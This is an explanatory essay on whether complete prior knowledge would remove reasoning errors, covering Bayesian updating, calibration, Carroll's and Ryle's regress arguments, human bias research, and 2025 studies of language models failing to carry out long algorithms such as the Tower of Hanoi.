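# Would complete prior knowledge eliminate reasoning errors and the limits on learning?

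## What complete knowledge could mean

Epistemology (the branch of philosophy concerned with knowledge), statistics, and learning theory (the mathematics of how people and machines learn from examples) all study what a reasoner should conclude from its evidence. Researchers in these fields have found many rules for this, including the rules of logic and probability and the principles of experimental design. People often break these rules or don't know them, and it seems fair to blame a large part of human error on that. One may therefore ask what would happen if a reasoner, human or machine, knew all the good rules from the start.

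One might claim that a reasoner with complete prior knowledge would make no mistakes. One might also claim that it could learn arbitrarily fast, needing only a handful of observations, or perhaps one, where other people need thousands.

Descartes came close to making both claims in a single sentence. In the *Rules for the Direction of the Mind*, an unfinished treatise that he probably wrote in the 1620s, he defined a method as a set of reliable and easy rules. *Descartes' Method* (2020), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, quotes a translation in which anyone who follows the rules exactly will "never take what is false to be true" and will waste no mental effort. His version of the second claim was more cautious about speed, since he expected knowledge to grow gradually and only as far as a person's capacity allows. By 1637, he believed that he had both the method and the basic laws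 of physics, but he conceded in the *Discourse on Method* that he still needed observations. The laws of nature are so general, he wrote, that he could derive almost any particular effect from them in several different ways, and he knew no better way to find the right one than to seek observations that would come out differently in each case.

### Learning from evidence by Bayes' rule

A coin example introduces the probability terms needed to test the claims. Suppose a coin is either fair or lands heads 60% of the time, and the reasoner considers nothing else possible. These two possibilities make up the reasoner's hypothesis space, the set of possibilities to which it gives any probability. Before the first flip, the reasoner gives each a probability of one half, and these starting probabilities are its prior.

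Together with the result of the first flip, that makes four possibilities:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 25% | 25% |
| Biased coin | 30% | 20% |

Now the coin lands heads. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, the reasoner should reduce the probability of every possibility that the evidence rules out to zero, then multiply the rest by a common factor so that they again add up to 1. Here the probabilities in the tails column become zero, leaving 25% and 30%, which add up to 55%. Dividing each by 0.55 gives about 45.5% for the fair coin and 54.5% for the biased one.

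Bayes' rule is the same procedure in one line, for a hypothesis H and evidence E:

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E)

P(H) is the prior, and P(H | E) is the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence. P(E | H) is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, which is 0.6 for a head from the biased coin. Statisticians call it the likelihood of the hypothesis. In *Bayesianism II*, Easwaran (2011) finds this name confusing, with good reason, since it is a probability of the evidence. For the coin, the rule gives 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.55, or about 0.545, as before. The calculation is easier in odds. The prior odds of 1 to 1, multiplied by 0.6/0.5, become 1.2 to 1. Each head multiplies the odds by 1.2 and each tail by 0.8, so ten heads in a row would bring them from 1 to 1 to about 6 to 1.

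The reasoner has learned very little from one flip. Information theory measures information in bits, where one bit is the information gained from the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely. "Is this the biased coin?" is such a question, so the reasoner lacks one bit. A single flip supplies about 0.007 bits on average, because both coins land heads about half the time and either result is nearly as likely with one coin as with the other. The sample complexity of a problem is the number of observations a learner needs to bring its error below a stated level. Here that could be the number of flips after which the reasoner picks the wrong coin at most one time in twenty. The second claim is about this number, not about how long the reasoner has to think about each flip.

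### Mistakes and bad luck

Suppose the coin was fair. The head then moved the reasoner away from the truth, to 54.5% confidence in a false hypothesis. In the sense the first claim requires, a mistake is a worse conclusion than one's information supports. The reasoner made no such mistake, because one head supports exactly 54.5%. Someone who jumped to 90% after the same head would have made a mistake, even if the coin had turned out to be biased.

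In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their textbook on artificial intelligence, Russell and Norvig use a street accident to distinguish acting rationally from knowing what will happen. A man sees an old friend across the Champs-Élysées and, with no traffic nearby, starts to cross. A cargo door that has fallen off an airliner at 33,000 feet kills him. He was still rational to cross, because on their account rationality depends on the measure of success, the actions available, the agent's prior knowledge and what it has perceived so far, and he neither knew about the door nor saw it. But a person who steps into a busy road without looking makes a mistake, even with no evidence of an oncoming truck, because looking first would have improved the expected result.

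People find it hard to keep this distinction in mind. Baron and Hershey reported in 1988 that people judge a surgeon's decision to operate as more reasonable when they know the operation succeeded than when they know it failed. *Belief bias and representation in assessing the Bayesian rationality of others* cites this result as an instance of outcome bias.

Weather forecasts allow a more exact treatment. Foster and Vohra (2011) begin *Calibration* with a forecaster who gives rain a 25% chance and then sees it rain, and they ask whether the forecast was in error. In the reverse case, which is perhaps clearer, a forecaster who gives rain an 80% chance expects one such day in five to stay dry. A single dry day therefore does not make the forecast mistaken, and is at most very weak evidence against it.

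Forecasts can be checked over a long record. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, calls forecasters well calibrated if, for example, 30% of the events they give a 30% probability happen in the long run. Murphy and Winkler found in 1977 that experienced weather forecasters mostly pass this test. Pundits have done much worse, by margins that bad luck hardly explains. In Philip Tetlock's study of ten-year forecasts about markets and world politics, quoted by Foster and Vohra, optimists gave a 65% probability to rosy scenarios that happened 15% of the time, and pessimists gave 70% to bleak ones that happened 12% of the time.

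However, a perfectly calibrated forecaster can still make mistakes. If wet and dry days always alternate, a forecaster who gives a 50% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, and so is one who correctly alternates between 0% and 100%. The forecaster who keeps saying 50% is making a mistake by the definition above, because the record of past days soon supports a much better forecast.

A loss function sets a penalty for each combination of forecast and outcome. Haussler and Barron (1992) use two in *How Well do Bayes Methods Work for On-Line Prediction of {±1} values*. For yes-or-no predictions, the penalty is 1 if the prediction is wrong and 0 if it is right. For forecasts with probabilities, they use log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits. If the forecast is an 80% chance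 of rain, the loss is 0.32 bits on a wet day and 2.32 bits on a dry one. If it rains on 80% of such days, the average loss is 0.72 bits.

A bolder forecaster who says 95% loses only 0.07 bits on each wet day, and so does better four days out of five. But the loss on each dry day is 4.32 bits, which raises the average to 0.92. If a forecaster knows only that it rains on 80% of such days, forecasting 80% gives the lowest average loss. That loss of 0.72 bits is irreducible error, which even someone who knew the true process would incur, because the outcomes are partly random. A false prediction therefore does not refute the first claim. The claim fails only if a reasoner with all the good methods would still incur some of the avoidable loss, such as the extra 0.2 bits from forecasting 95%.

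### Four levels of knowledge

"Complete knowledge" could mean at least four things, each of which asks for more than the one before.

1. Good methods. The reasoner knows the rules of logic and probability, Bayes' rule among them, and knows how to design an informative experiment. It knows what to do with a head, but the rules do not tell it what to believe before the first flip.
2. Good methods and a correct prior. The reasoner also knows, say, that someone drew the coin at random from a bag with equal numbers of fair and biased coins.
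3. Good methods, a correct prior and every logical consequence of what it knows. No calculation stands between the reasoner and anything that its knowledge implies.
4. The true state of the world. The reasoner knows which coin this is.

Level 1 does not settle whether someone who has seen a hundred ravens, all of them black, should now be more confident that the next one will be black. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the core rules of Bayesian reasoning leave this open because the answer depends on the prior. Someone who draws red cards from a shuffled pack, and keeps them out, should grow less confident with each one that the next will be red. A person who reasoned about ravens in the same way would have a bad prior but would break no rule of probability.

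A prior is correct if the data arise through the two-step process that Haussler and Barron describe. Chance first selects a state of nature with the probabilities that the prior gives, then produces the observations as that state dictates. The bag of coins fits this description exactly. When data arise this way, no prediction method has a lower expected loss than Bayes' rule with that prior.

The bag example fits ravens less well, and it doesn't fit the laws of physics at all. Philosophers disagree about whether there is a correct prior to know for questions like these. Subjective Bayesians permit any coherent prior, which for most of them means one that obeys the laws of probability. Objective Bayesians also require the prior to be free from bias, which they take to mean, roughly, that it spreads probability evenly unless there is a reason not to. If the subjective Bayesians are right, level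 2 adds nothing to level 1 for these questions, and two reasoners could look at the same ravens and disagree without either making an error.

Forecasters can also become well calibrated without a correct prior. Dawid shows that, under fairly weak conditions, this will almost certainly happen in the long run if their model includes the true process and their prior rules out no part of that model. A correct prior helps before then, when there are still few data.

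Levels 2 and 3 differ in deduction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* quotes the statistician Leonard Savage on a bet about a remote digit of pi. A reasoner at level 2 may know how to compute the digit. At level 3 it already has the digit, an idealisation that philosophers call logical omniscience. A reasoner at level 3 is an ideal learner, with a correct prior and unlimited computation, but it does not know in advance the answer it is trying to learn. Economists have traditionally required more of a perfectly rational agent. Their agent can solve any problem of choice, however complex, and also has complete information about its options and perfect foresight of the consequences, which combines levels 3 and 4.

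Level 4 differs in kind because the agent knows the true state of nature before seeing any data. Haussler and Barron imagine such an agent as an "omniscient scientist" who is "also a Bayesian, but a better informed one". The scientist's prior gives probability 1 to the truth and 0 to everything else, so applying Bayes' rule never changes it. If the prior for the biased coin is 1, the posterior is 1 after a head, a tail or a thousand flips. The scientist still cannot say how the next flip will land. Russell and Norvig use "omniscience" in a stronger sense, to mean knowing the actual outcomes of one's actions. That knowledge would have kept the man from crossing the Champs-Élysées. In either sense, an omniscient agent has nothing left to learn about which coin it is. Russell and Norvig write that an agent that knows its environment completely in advance "need not perceive or learn".

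The prior knowledge does have to be right, though. Their example of what happens otherwise is the dung beetle, which digs a nest, lays its eggs and fetches a ball of dung to plug the entrance. If someone takes the ball away on the way back, the beetle carries on and makes the motions of plugging the nest without it. Certainty ends learning whether or not the belief is true, and that is harmless only at level 4.

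A version of this point appears in Plato's *Meno*. In the passage that Haslanger's *Meno and the Paradox of Inquiry* sets out, Socrates restates a puzzle: nobody can search for what they know, because they have no need to, or for what they don't know, because they wouldn't know what to look for. The first half fairly describes level 4. Both claims about complete knowledge are true there, but trivially, because a reasoner that has the answer draws no wrong conclusion about it, needs no data, and learns nothing. The claims have content only at levels 1 to 3, where the second half of the puzzle no longer applies. Someone who wonders which coin this is knows what to look for. There are two candidates, each with its own rate of heads, so they can flip the coin and count.

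## Knowing a rule and following it

A reasoner who knows Bayes' rule knows that a head multiplies the odds on the biased coin by 1.2, but may still not do the multiplication when the coin lands heads. The logician Lewis Carroll published a short dialogue about this gap in the journal *Mind* in 1895.

### Carroll's regress

Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, takes one small step from the first proposition of Euclid's geometry. It has two premises and a conclusion:

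- A: Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- B: Two sides of this triangle are both equal to the same thing.
- Z: Those two sides are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but not that Z must be true if they are, and it challenges Achilles to force it, by logic, to accept Z. Achilles asks it to grant C: if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise agrees, provided that Achilles writes C down. But getting from A, B and C to Z still takes an inference, so Achilles asks for D: if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants that too, and then it wants E. When the narrator passes by some months later, they have reached step 1,001, and the Tortoise expects several million more.

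A and B already imply Z, so C adds nothing to what the premises imply. C correctly describes the step from A and B to Z, but the Tortoise doesn't take that step, and Achilles can't fix that by adding more descriptions.

Logicians account for this point in formal systems by separating axioms, which are statements, from rules of inference, which permit one to write down a new statement. The best-known rule, modus ponens, lets one pass from "P" and "if P then Q" to "Q". A logician can turn nearly all the other rules into axioms, but without any rules, nobody can derive anything beyond the axioms.

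According to Abeles and Moktefi (2017) in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, serious logicians responded immediately to Carroll's earlier puzzle about a barbershop, but none responded to his Tortoise puzzle during his lifetime. Philosophers of logic now treat the Tortoise puzzle as a classic.

Complete knowledge of methods cannot consist only of accepting a complete list of true statements about methods. A reasoner who accepted every statement on the list but had no other knowledge would draw no conclusions. At least some of its knowledge must be a tendency to move from one belief to another, and nothing on the list guarantees that this tendency will operate every time it should.

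### Ryle's chess player

In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1946) retells Carroll's puzzle, which he said he had never seen solved. In his version, a pupil understands an argument's premises and its conclusion but can't see that one follows from the other. The teacher supplies the extra "if" statement, and the pupil recites it but still can't see the connection. Ryle writes that "The dull reasoner is not ignorant; he is inefficient." He argues that the teacher mistakes a rule of inference for one more fact, when knowing the rule means being able to make the inference.

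Ryle also gives an example from chess, which is closer to ordinary life. A clever player tells a stupid opponent every rule, tactical maxim and trick he can think of. The opponent memorises them all and can recite them on demand, yet he may go on playing badly. Ryle considers the objection that the opponent doesn't really know the maxims but has only memorised them, as a schoolboy memorises the multiplication table, and that he would play well if he considered them seriously during the game. Ryle replies that a stupid player probably won't think of the right maxim when he needs it. Even if he happens to, he may not see that it fits the position, or he may see that it fits and still not know what move it recommends.

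A person can also know facts without being able to use them. Ryle imagines someone who can recite a list of road distances, including the one from Oxford to Henley. This person can't work out how far the village of Nettlebed is from Oxford, even when told how far it is from Henley. Ryle calls this museum-possession of knowledge, as opposed to workshop-possession. If he is right, a large stock of prior facts would help a reasoner little unless it could also use them.

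*The Concept of Mind* (Ryle, 1949) gave the general argument its best-known form three years later. It attacks what Ryle calls the intellectualist legend, the idea that an act is intelligent only because the agent first considered a suitable principle and then followed it. But considering a principle is itself something people do well or badly. If doing it well required first considering another principle well, and so on, nobody could ever begin.

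Ryle says the regress arises in two places. The first is in choosing a principle. A hero about to swim out to a drowning man knows thousands of maxims, so why does a moral one come to mind and not a recipe or a rule of formal logic? A further maxim about how to choose maxims would raise the same question. The second is in applying the principle to the case, because any maxim is general and can't specify every detail of the situation. A soldier who accepts all the strategic principles of the Prussian military theorist Clausewitz isn't a shrewd general until he can apply them.

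In probability theory, too, someone who knows Bayes' rule still has to recognise that a question calls for it and work out which numbers go where. A doctor looking at a test result has to do both before using the rule to calculate the new odds.

### Is knowing how a kind of knowing that?

Philosophers still disagree about how much Ryle proved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* sets out one version of his regress in three premises: that anyone who acts uses knowledge of how to act, that knowing how to do something consists in knowing some proposition, and that using knowledge of a proposition requires contemplating it. Contemplating is itself an action, so it requires knowing and contemplating another proposition, and so on.

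The premise about contemplation is the easiest to give up. The philosopher Carl Ginet pointed out that a man leaving a room turns the knob and pushes the door automatically, acting on his knowledge that doors open this way without formulating the thought. If Ginet is right, Ryle refuted the view that intelligent people consult their rules before acting, but left open whether their skill consists in knowing something true. Some scholars think Ryle meant to show no more than that.

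Ginet's reply leaves the problem of choosing a principle unsolved, however. Brian Weatherson has revived the regress with cases such as remembering to check a car's blind spot when reversing. The driver doesn't need to decide to remember, but remembering at the right moment is still intelligent, and so is applying the appropriate piece of knowledge. If know-how must guide every intelligent performance, intended or not, and know-how is only more propositional knowledge, then we must again ask what prompts us to apply that knowledge. Defenders of the propositional view can answer that a performance may be evidence of know-how that didn't guide it, much as a tree's rings are evidence of its age.

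Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson gave the most influential defence of that view in 2001. On their account, knowing how to swim means knowing, of some particular way of moving, that it is a way to swim. An obvious counterexample is a beginner whose instructor points at a swimmer and says, correctly, that this is a way the beginner could swim too. The beginner believes her and so knows a proposition of the required kind, but would still drown in deep water.

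Stanley and Williamson's defenders reply that the beginner knows the proposition in the wrong way, by watching, whereas a swimmer knows it under a "practical mode of presentation". Critics find this obscure, or suspect that it is the ability under another name. Glick (2015), in *Practical modes of presentation*, argues that it doesn't solve the problem, and Noë (2005), in *Against intellectualism*, finds no reason in Stanley and Williamson's paper to take their thesis seriously. Carlotta Pavese has tried to make the idea more definite by comparing it to a computer program, which breaks a task into ever smaller parts until it reaches operations that the machine can already perform. On her view, someone who represents swimming practically has broken it down into movements they can already make, and can therefore swim.

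This dispute matters less to the question of complete knowledge than one might expect. If Ryle is right, a reasoner could know every truth about good reasoning and still reason badly. If Stanley and Williamson are right, a reasoner with complete knowledge would know how to reason well, but only because complete knowledge would then include practical knowledge, which nobody can teach just by stating facts. Both sides agree that the beginner at the poolside lacks something, but they disagree about whether to call it knowledge.

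Having an ability doesn't ensure that one uses it, either. Ryle admits that he often persuaded himself to smoke less while he was filling and lighting his pipe. He understood the argument, accepted its conclusion, and presumably knew how to put the pipe away.

### Missing rules and failed overrides

The psychologists Stanovich and West (2014) draw a more practical version of the distinction in *What intelligence tests miss*. They separate errors people make because they never properly learned the relevant rule from errors people make because they accept the first answer that comes to mind.

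A medical test shows how not knowing a rule can lead to an error. A virus infects one person in 1,000, and the test always detects it but also gives a positive result for 5% of uninfected people. If a randomly chosen person tests positive, the chance that they are infected is about 2%, but the most common estimate is 95%. Before the test, the odds of infection are 1 to 999. A positive result is 20 times as likely for an infected person as for an uninfected one, so the odds become 20 to 999. Someone who has never learned to take the rarity of the disease into account can't be expected to find this answer.

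Medical training doesn't reliably teach the rule. *Rationality* (Sosis and Bishop, 2013) describes a study that asked 60 students and staff at Harvard Medical School nearly the same question. Almost half said 95%, the average answer was 56%, and only 18% gave the answer that follows from Bayes' rule. The question was slightly unfair because it did not state how often the test detects a real case, but studies that included this figure found similar results.

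A test by the psychologist Shane Frederick provides an even simpler example of a failed override. A bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. How much is the ball? Many people say 10 pence, but then the bat would cost £1.10 and the pair £1.20. The right answer is 5 pence, and Frederick found that many students at MIT, Princeton and Harvard got it wrong. They could surely have solved x + (x + 1) = 1.10, and checking the answer takes a few seconds, but 10 pence came to mind and they stopped there. This differs from a slip, which is a mistake made while following the procedure, because these students never started the algebra.

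Complete knowledge of methods would, by definition, eliminate errors caused by missing rules. It would do little to reduce failed overrides, because the students who answered 10 pence already knew the rule.

A wrong answer alone often doesn't reveal which kind of error produced it. Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage gave people diagnosis problems stated in whole numbers of people instead of percentages. In the virus example, one person in 1,000 has the disease and tests positive, and so do about 50 of the 999 who don't have it, so only one of the 51 people who test positive has the disease. Sosis and Bishop report that most people reasoned in accordance with Bayes' rule on problems in this form, without any instruction in it. Counting was enough to solve the problems, but percentages did not prompt people to count. People who fail on the percentages therefore seem to have the rule in a form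 that only some wordings of the problem prompt them to use, which is close to what Stanley and Williamson's defenders mean by a mode of presentation.

The philosopher L. J. Cohen went further, arguing that adults without any education in logic or probability have sound reasoning competence, and that their errors come from lapses of attention, memory and the like. Sosis and Bishop doubt this. They suggest that reasoning may be less like eyesight than like playing the saxophone, which most people do badly without training. But if Cohen is right, that is a problem for the idea that knowledge prevents error, because ordinary people would already have the competence that complete knowledge of methods is supposed to provide, and would have made all the errors psychologists have recorded in spite of it.

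Intelligence doesn't close the gap between knowing a rule and following it. Stanovich and West report correlations of roughly 0.20 to 0.35 between cognitive ability and performance on tests of probabilistic and scientific reasoning, which means that ability accounts for about 4% to 12% of the variation in performance. *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability* (Stanovich and West, 2008) reports seven studies in which many classic biases were uncorrelated with ability, including framing effects, in which a change of wording changes the choice. This holds when each participant sees only one version of a problem. Someone who saw both wordings side by side could notice that they describe the same options. With only one, nothing suggests an inconsistency, so an able person has no more reason than anyone else to stop and think.

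In later work, *Overcoming Miserly Processing*, Stanovich (2016) holds that a correct answer has three requirements, which are knowing the rule, noticing that the first response needs overriding, and sustaining the override until a better answer is ready. These requirements depend on one another, since a person who has practised a rule until it is second nature is more likely to notice when a quick answer breaks it. Very thorough knowledge should therefore also prevent some failed overrides, though the practice behind that knowledge, rather than the knowledge itself, prevents them.

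### Errors among experts

If knowing the rules were enough to prevent these errors, people who use the rules for a living should make few of them. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who began the modern study of such biases, tested this in *Belief in the law of small numbers* (1971) with a questionnaire that 84 professional psychologists answered.

In one question, Tversky and Kahneman told people at meetings of the Mathematical Psychology Group and the American Psychological Association about an experiment on 20 subjects that had given a statistically significant result, with z = 2.23. This means the measured effect was 2.23 times its standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance. They asked how likely it was that 10 more subjects, analyzed separately, would give a significant result on a one-tailed test. The median answer was 85%.

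The correct figure takes a few lines to work out. Suppose the true effect is as large as the first experiment measured. The expected z grows with the square root of the number of subjects, so 10 subjects should give 2.23 × √(10/20), or about 1.58. This is just short of the 1.645 that the one-tailed test requires, so the probability of a significant result is about 47%. For an 85% chance, the researcher would need about 29 new subjects. Even 47% is probably too high, because a significant result is more often than not partly due to luck, and the true effect is then smaller than the measured one.

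This calculation requires only introductory statistics, and most members of the Mathematical Psychology Group could presumably have done it easily. They seem to have relied instead on intuition, which led them to expect a small sample to closely resemble the population. The study is limited as evidence because the respondents were volunteers filling in a form at a conference, so it measures what experts believe when they don't calculate. The published account is also thin. Peer Community In, a service that reviews study plans, called the original article "shockingly sparse" on its methods when it recommended a replication planned by Hong and Feldman in 2023.

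The bias persists when people have an incentive to answer well, at least outside the profession. Benjamin, Moore and Rabin (2017) gave participants such an incentive in the two experiments reported in *Biased Beliefs About Random Samples*. The participants overestimated how often short sequences of coin flips come out balanced between heads and tails. For large samples, they underestimated how reliably the proportion of heads comes close to a half.

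Both beliefs would distort learning about the coin that is either fair or lands heads 60% of the time. Seven heads in ten flips should move the odds that the coin is biased from 1 to 1 to only about 1.8 to 1. Someone who thinks a fair coin rarely strays that far in ten flips will become much too confident that it is biased. Six hundred heads in a thousand flips should move the odds to more than 500 million to 1, but someone who thinks large samples often stray that far will remain much too doubtful. Either person could know Bayes' rule perfectly and apply it correctly, and still reach the wrong odds because they put the wrong likelihoods into it.

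Philosophers are another kind of expert, with long training in spotting irrelevant differences between cases. In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) gave professional philosophers and other academics two kinds of problem. In the first, participants judged whether it is permissible to kill one person to save several from a runaway trolley, and the experimenters varied the order of the cases. The second, adapted from Tversky and Kahneman, was a choice between a policy with a certain outcome and a gamble. With 600 people in danger, the certain policy can be described as saving 200 people or as resulting in 400 deaths. People tend to prefer it when they read the first description and to prefer the gamble when they read the second.

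The order and the wording influenced the philosophers as much as they influenced the other academics. Making people wait and encouraging them to consider other ways of describing the case didn't reduce the effects. The effects were no smaller among philosophers who said they already knew about trolley problems or framing effects, or even those who claimed expertise on the issues in question. This result is harder to explain away than that of the conference questionnaire, because the experimenters gave people time and a hint. But each person still saw only one wording of the choice, so they had to think of the other one themselves.

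### What telling and training achieve

Kristal and Santos (2021), in *G.I. Joe Phenomena*, ask why knowing about a bias so often fails to remove it. Their title refers to an American cartoon that told children that knowing is half the battle. They distinguish biases that persist despite knowledge from biases that knowledge could correct if people thought of it in time. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, an example of the first kind, arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal even to someone who has measured them. That person can still believe the lines are equal, so complete knowledge could prevent the false belief, though not the false impression. When the problem is attention, the knowledge has to come to mind at the right moment, and the chess player's maxims did not.

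Ryle wrote that people can be told truths but acquire methods only through exercises, with criticism and example. He distinguished this training from drill, which produces blind habits like those of a circus seal. A recruit who learns to read maps learns what mistakes are and how to correct them, so he can judge his own performance.

Morewedge and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions*, came close to testing the difference between knowing a rule and following it. In each of two experiments, participants had a single session of training against three biases, either watching an instructional video or playing a computer game. One experiment included confirmation bias (the tendency to look for evidence that favours what one already believes), and the other included anchoring (the pull of an irrelevant number on an estimate). The video explained the biases, while the game also made players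 practise and gave them feedback on their errors.

| | Reduction in bias immediately | Reduction at least two months later |
|---|---|---|
| Video | at least 19% | at least 19% |
| Game | at least 32% | at least 24% |

The video worked better than one would expect from a strict reading of Ryle. Being told about a bias, with explanation and examples, removed about a fifth of it, and the gain lasted. The game's practice and feedback removed more, although some of that advantage had gone two months later. These figures are lower bounds across the experiments, so the exact gap between video and game means little. Much of the bias also remained, perhaps two thirds or more where the training worked least well. The improvement carried over to kinds of problem that the training had not covered, which one wouldn't expect if participants had only memorised the answers.

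A laboratory test that follows a lesson on bias may itself remind people to be careful. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, avoided this with 290 graduate students in three professional programmes. The students had one session of training against confirmation bias and, in their courses, solved a business case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*. Their timetables determined which came first, and nobody told them that the two were connected. Students trained before the case chose the inferior solution, which confirmed the initial hypothesis, less often than those not yet trained. Because the order was not randomised, the groups may have differed in other ways, and the result concerns one bias and one case. But the trained students had to recognise for themselves that the lesson applied.

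## Mistakes in carrying out a known procedure

A reasoner may know the right rule and see that it applies, and still drop a digit while following it. Practised people seldom make a mistake in any one step, but many calculations and proofs have hundreds of steps, and the small risks add up.

### How slips compound

If each step of a procedure goes right with probability p, independently of the other steps, then all n steps go right with probability pⁿ. At 99% accuracy per step, a 10-step procedure succeeds about 90% of the time, a 100-step procedure about 37% of the time, and a 1,000-step procedure about once in 23,000 attempts.

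Success and failure are equally likely when pⁿ = 1/2, which gives a length of n = ln(1/2) / ln p. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives the general form n = ln s / ln p, where s is the desired success rate.

| Accuracy per step | Steps at a 50% success rate | Steps at an 80% success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

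Someone who makes a tenth as many slips can carry out about ten times as many steps before making one. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% would barely change the score on a test of single steps, but it determines whether a 300-step procedure usually works.

The formula assumes that any slip ruins the result and that nobody goes back to correct one, which is often too strict. For example, someone judging whether the coin is fair or lands heads 60% of the time could update the odds after each of 1,000 flips. That takes 1,000 multiplications, and at 99% accuracy they will almost certainly get some wrong. They could instead count the heads and calculate the odds once at the end. Mistaking one tail for a head would then make the odds too high by a factor of 1.5, which makes no practical difference when they are already 500 million to 1. Knowing a better procedure can therefore make slips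 both rarer and less harmful. In a proof, however, one false step can make the conclusion worthless.

### Giving AI models the algorithm

When a person makes a mistake, it is hard to be sure that they knew the method. Experimenters can test this more directly with large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, by putting a complete method in the prompt and checking every step of the output. They did this several times in 2025, with models that newer ones have since surpassed.

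*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks on the first. The player must move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 5 disks take 31 moves, 8 take 255 and 10 take 1,023.

The experiment focused on reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. One of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved the puzzle nearly every time with 5 disks. The models began to fail badly at 7 or 8 disks, and with more disks their success rates fell to almost zero. Shojaee and colleagues then put the solution algorithm in the prompt, so the models only had to carry it out. Success rates did not improve, and they collapsed at about the same number of disks. The result was the same for another puzzle,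 in which red and blue checkers have to swap sides.

The Tower of Hanoi algorithm probably appears many times in the models' training data, so perhaps they already had it and the prompt added nothing. In that case, their failures without the prompt were also failures of execution. The checkers puzzle seems less familiar, though, and the algorithm didn't help there either.

Each move must have become harder to get right as the puzzle grew, although the algorithm stayed the same. With 8 disks, the first wrong move typically came at around move 40. If errors were independent and equally likely at every move, regardless of puzzle size, about half of all 31-move runs, the length of the 5-disk solution, would contain an error. Yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet made hardly any errors with 5 disks.

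Chance in the models' choice of words was not the main cause either. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and usually pick each token partly at random. When Shojaee and colleagues turned this randomness off in DeepSeek-R1, the model solved none of the 8-disk puzzles, though it had solved 18% of them with the randomness on.

### The dispute over output limits

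Critics soon objected that the models had reached the limit on how many tokens they could produce in one answer. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed to outputs in which a model cut its list of moves short to avoid making it too long. But by Lawsen's own estimate of 10 tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens is enough for 12 disks, and most models failed before 9. Lawsen concluded that the models were stopping earlier than they needed to. Shojaee and colleagues replied that the errors came too early in the list for this to explain them. With 10 disks, the first wrong move typically fell within the first 100 of 1,023. A model that stops early leaves its list incomplete, but the moves it does list should be correct.

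Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would solve the puzzle with 15 disks, and reported that they usually wrote a correct one. A computer running that program would make all 32,767 moves without error. Lawsen meant this result as a defence of the models, but it would equally illustrate the gap between having an algorithm and carrying it out. The result deserves little weight either way, because Lawsen ran too few trials for a proper statistical test and had an AI model, Claude Opus, do most of the writing.

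*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence by testing a model on only a few moves at a time. Each request started from the position the previous answer had reached, so no answer had to be long. The model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, still began to fail at around 8 disks. Two copies working together did worse and struggled with as few as 4, mostly because they moved disks back and forth in legal moves without making progress. These figures are rough because they come from one model and ten trials per puzzle size, but they make it unlikely that output limits explain the whole collapse.

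The critics were right about a different puzzle, River Crossing. Actors and their agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is present. The original study included cases with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which have no solution. Shojaee and colleagues later dropped these cases but noted that most models had already failed with three pairs. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat for four. The hardest cases were four or five pairs with a boat for three, which have few solutions. A long procedure is therefore not always difficult, and the formula pⁿ is useful only when p is measured on the task in question.

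### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needs almost no planning or prior knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of common five-letter words. At each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The researchers judged each addition against the model's own previous total, so that one early mistake would not make every later step count as wrong.

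Nearly all the models did the first step almost perfectly. In the main experiment, they had to answer without showing any working, and the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, its chance would have fallen to 50% only after about 69 turns. Accuracy per step fell as the run went on, whereas people usually get better at a repetitive task with practice.

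During a run, the text the model has to read grows longer, and the model's own mistakes accumulate in it. To separate these two effects, the experimenters wrote made-up histories and controlled how many of the model's earlier answers were wrong. Most models were less accurate at turn 100 than at turn 1 even when the history had no errors, so length alone lowered accuracy. Accuracy fell further as the history contained more errors. The largest models that answered without writing out their working were almost perfect at turn 100 with an error-free history, but they also got worse when the history contained mistakes.

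Sinha and colleagues suggest that this comes from how language models learn. Much of their training consists of predicting how a text continues, and a record full of wrong sums probably continues with another wrong sum. One slip therefore raises the chance of the next, so the assumption behind pⁿ that errors are independent is too optimistic.

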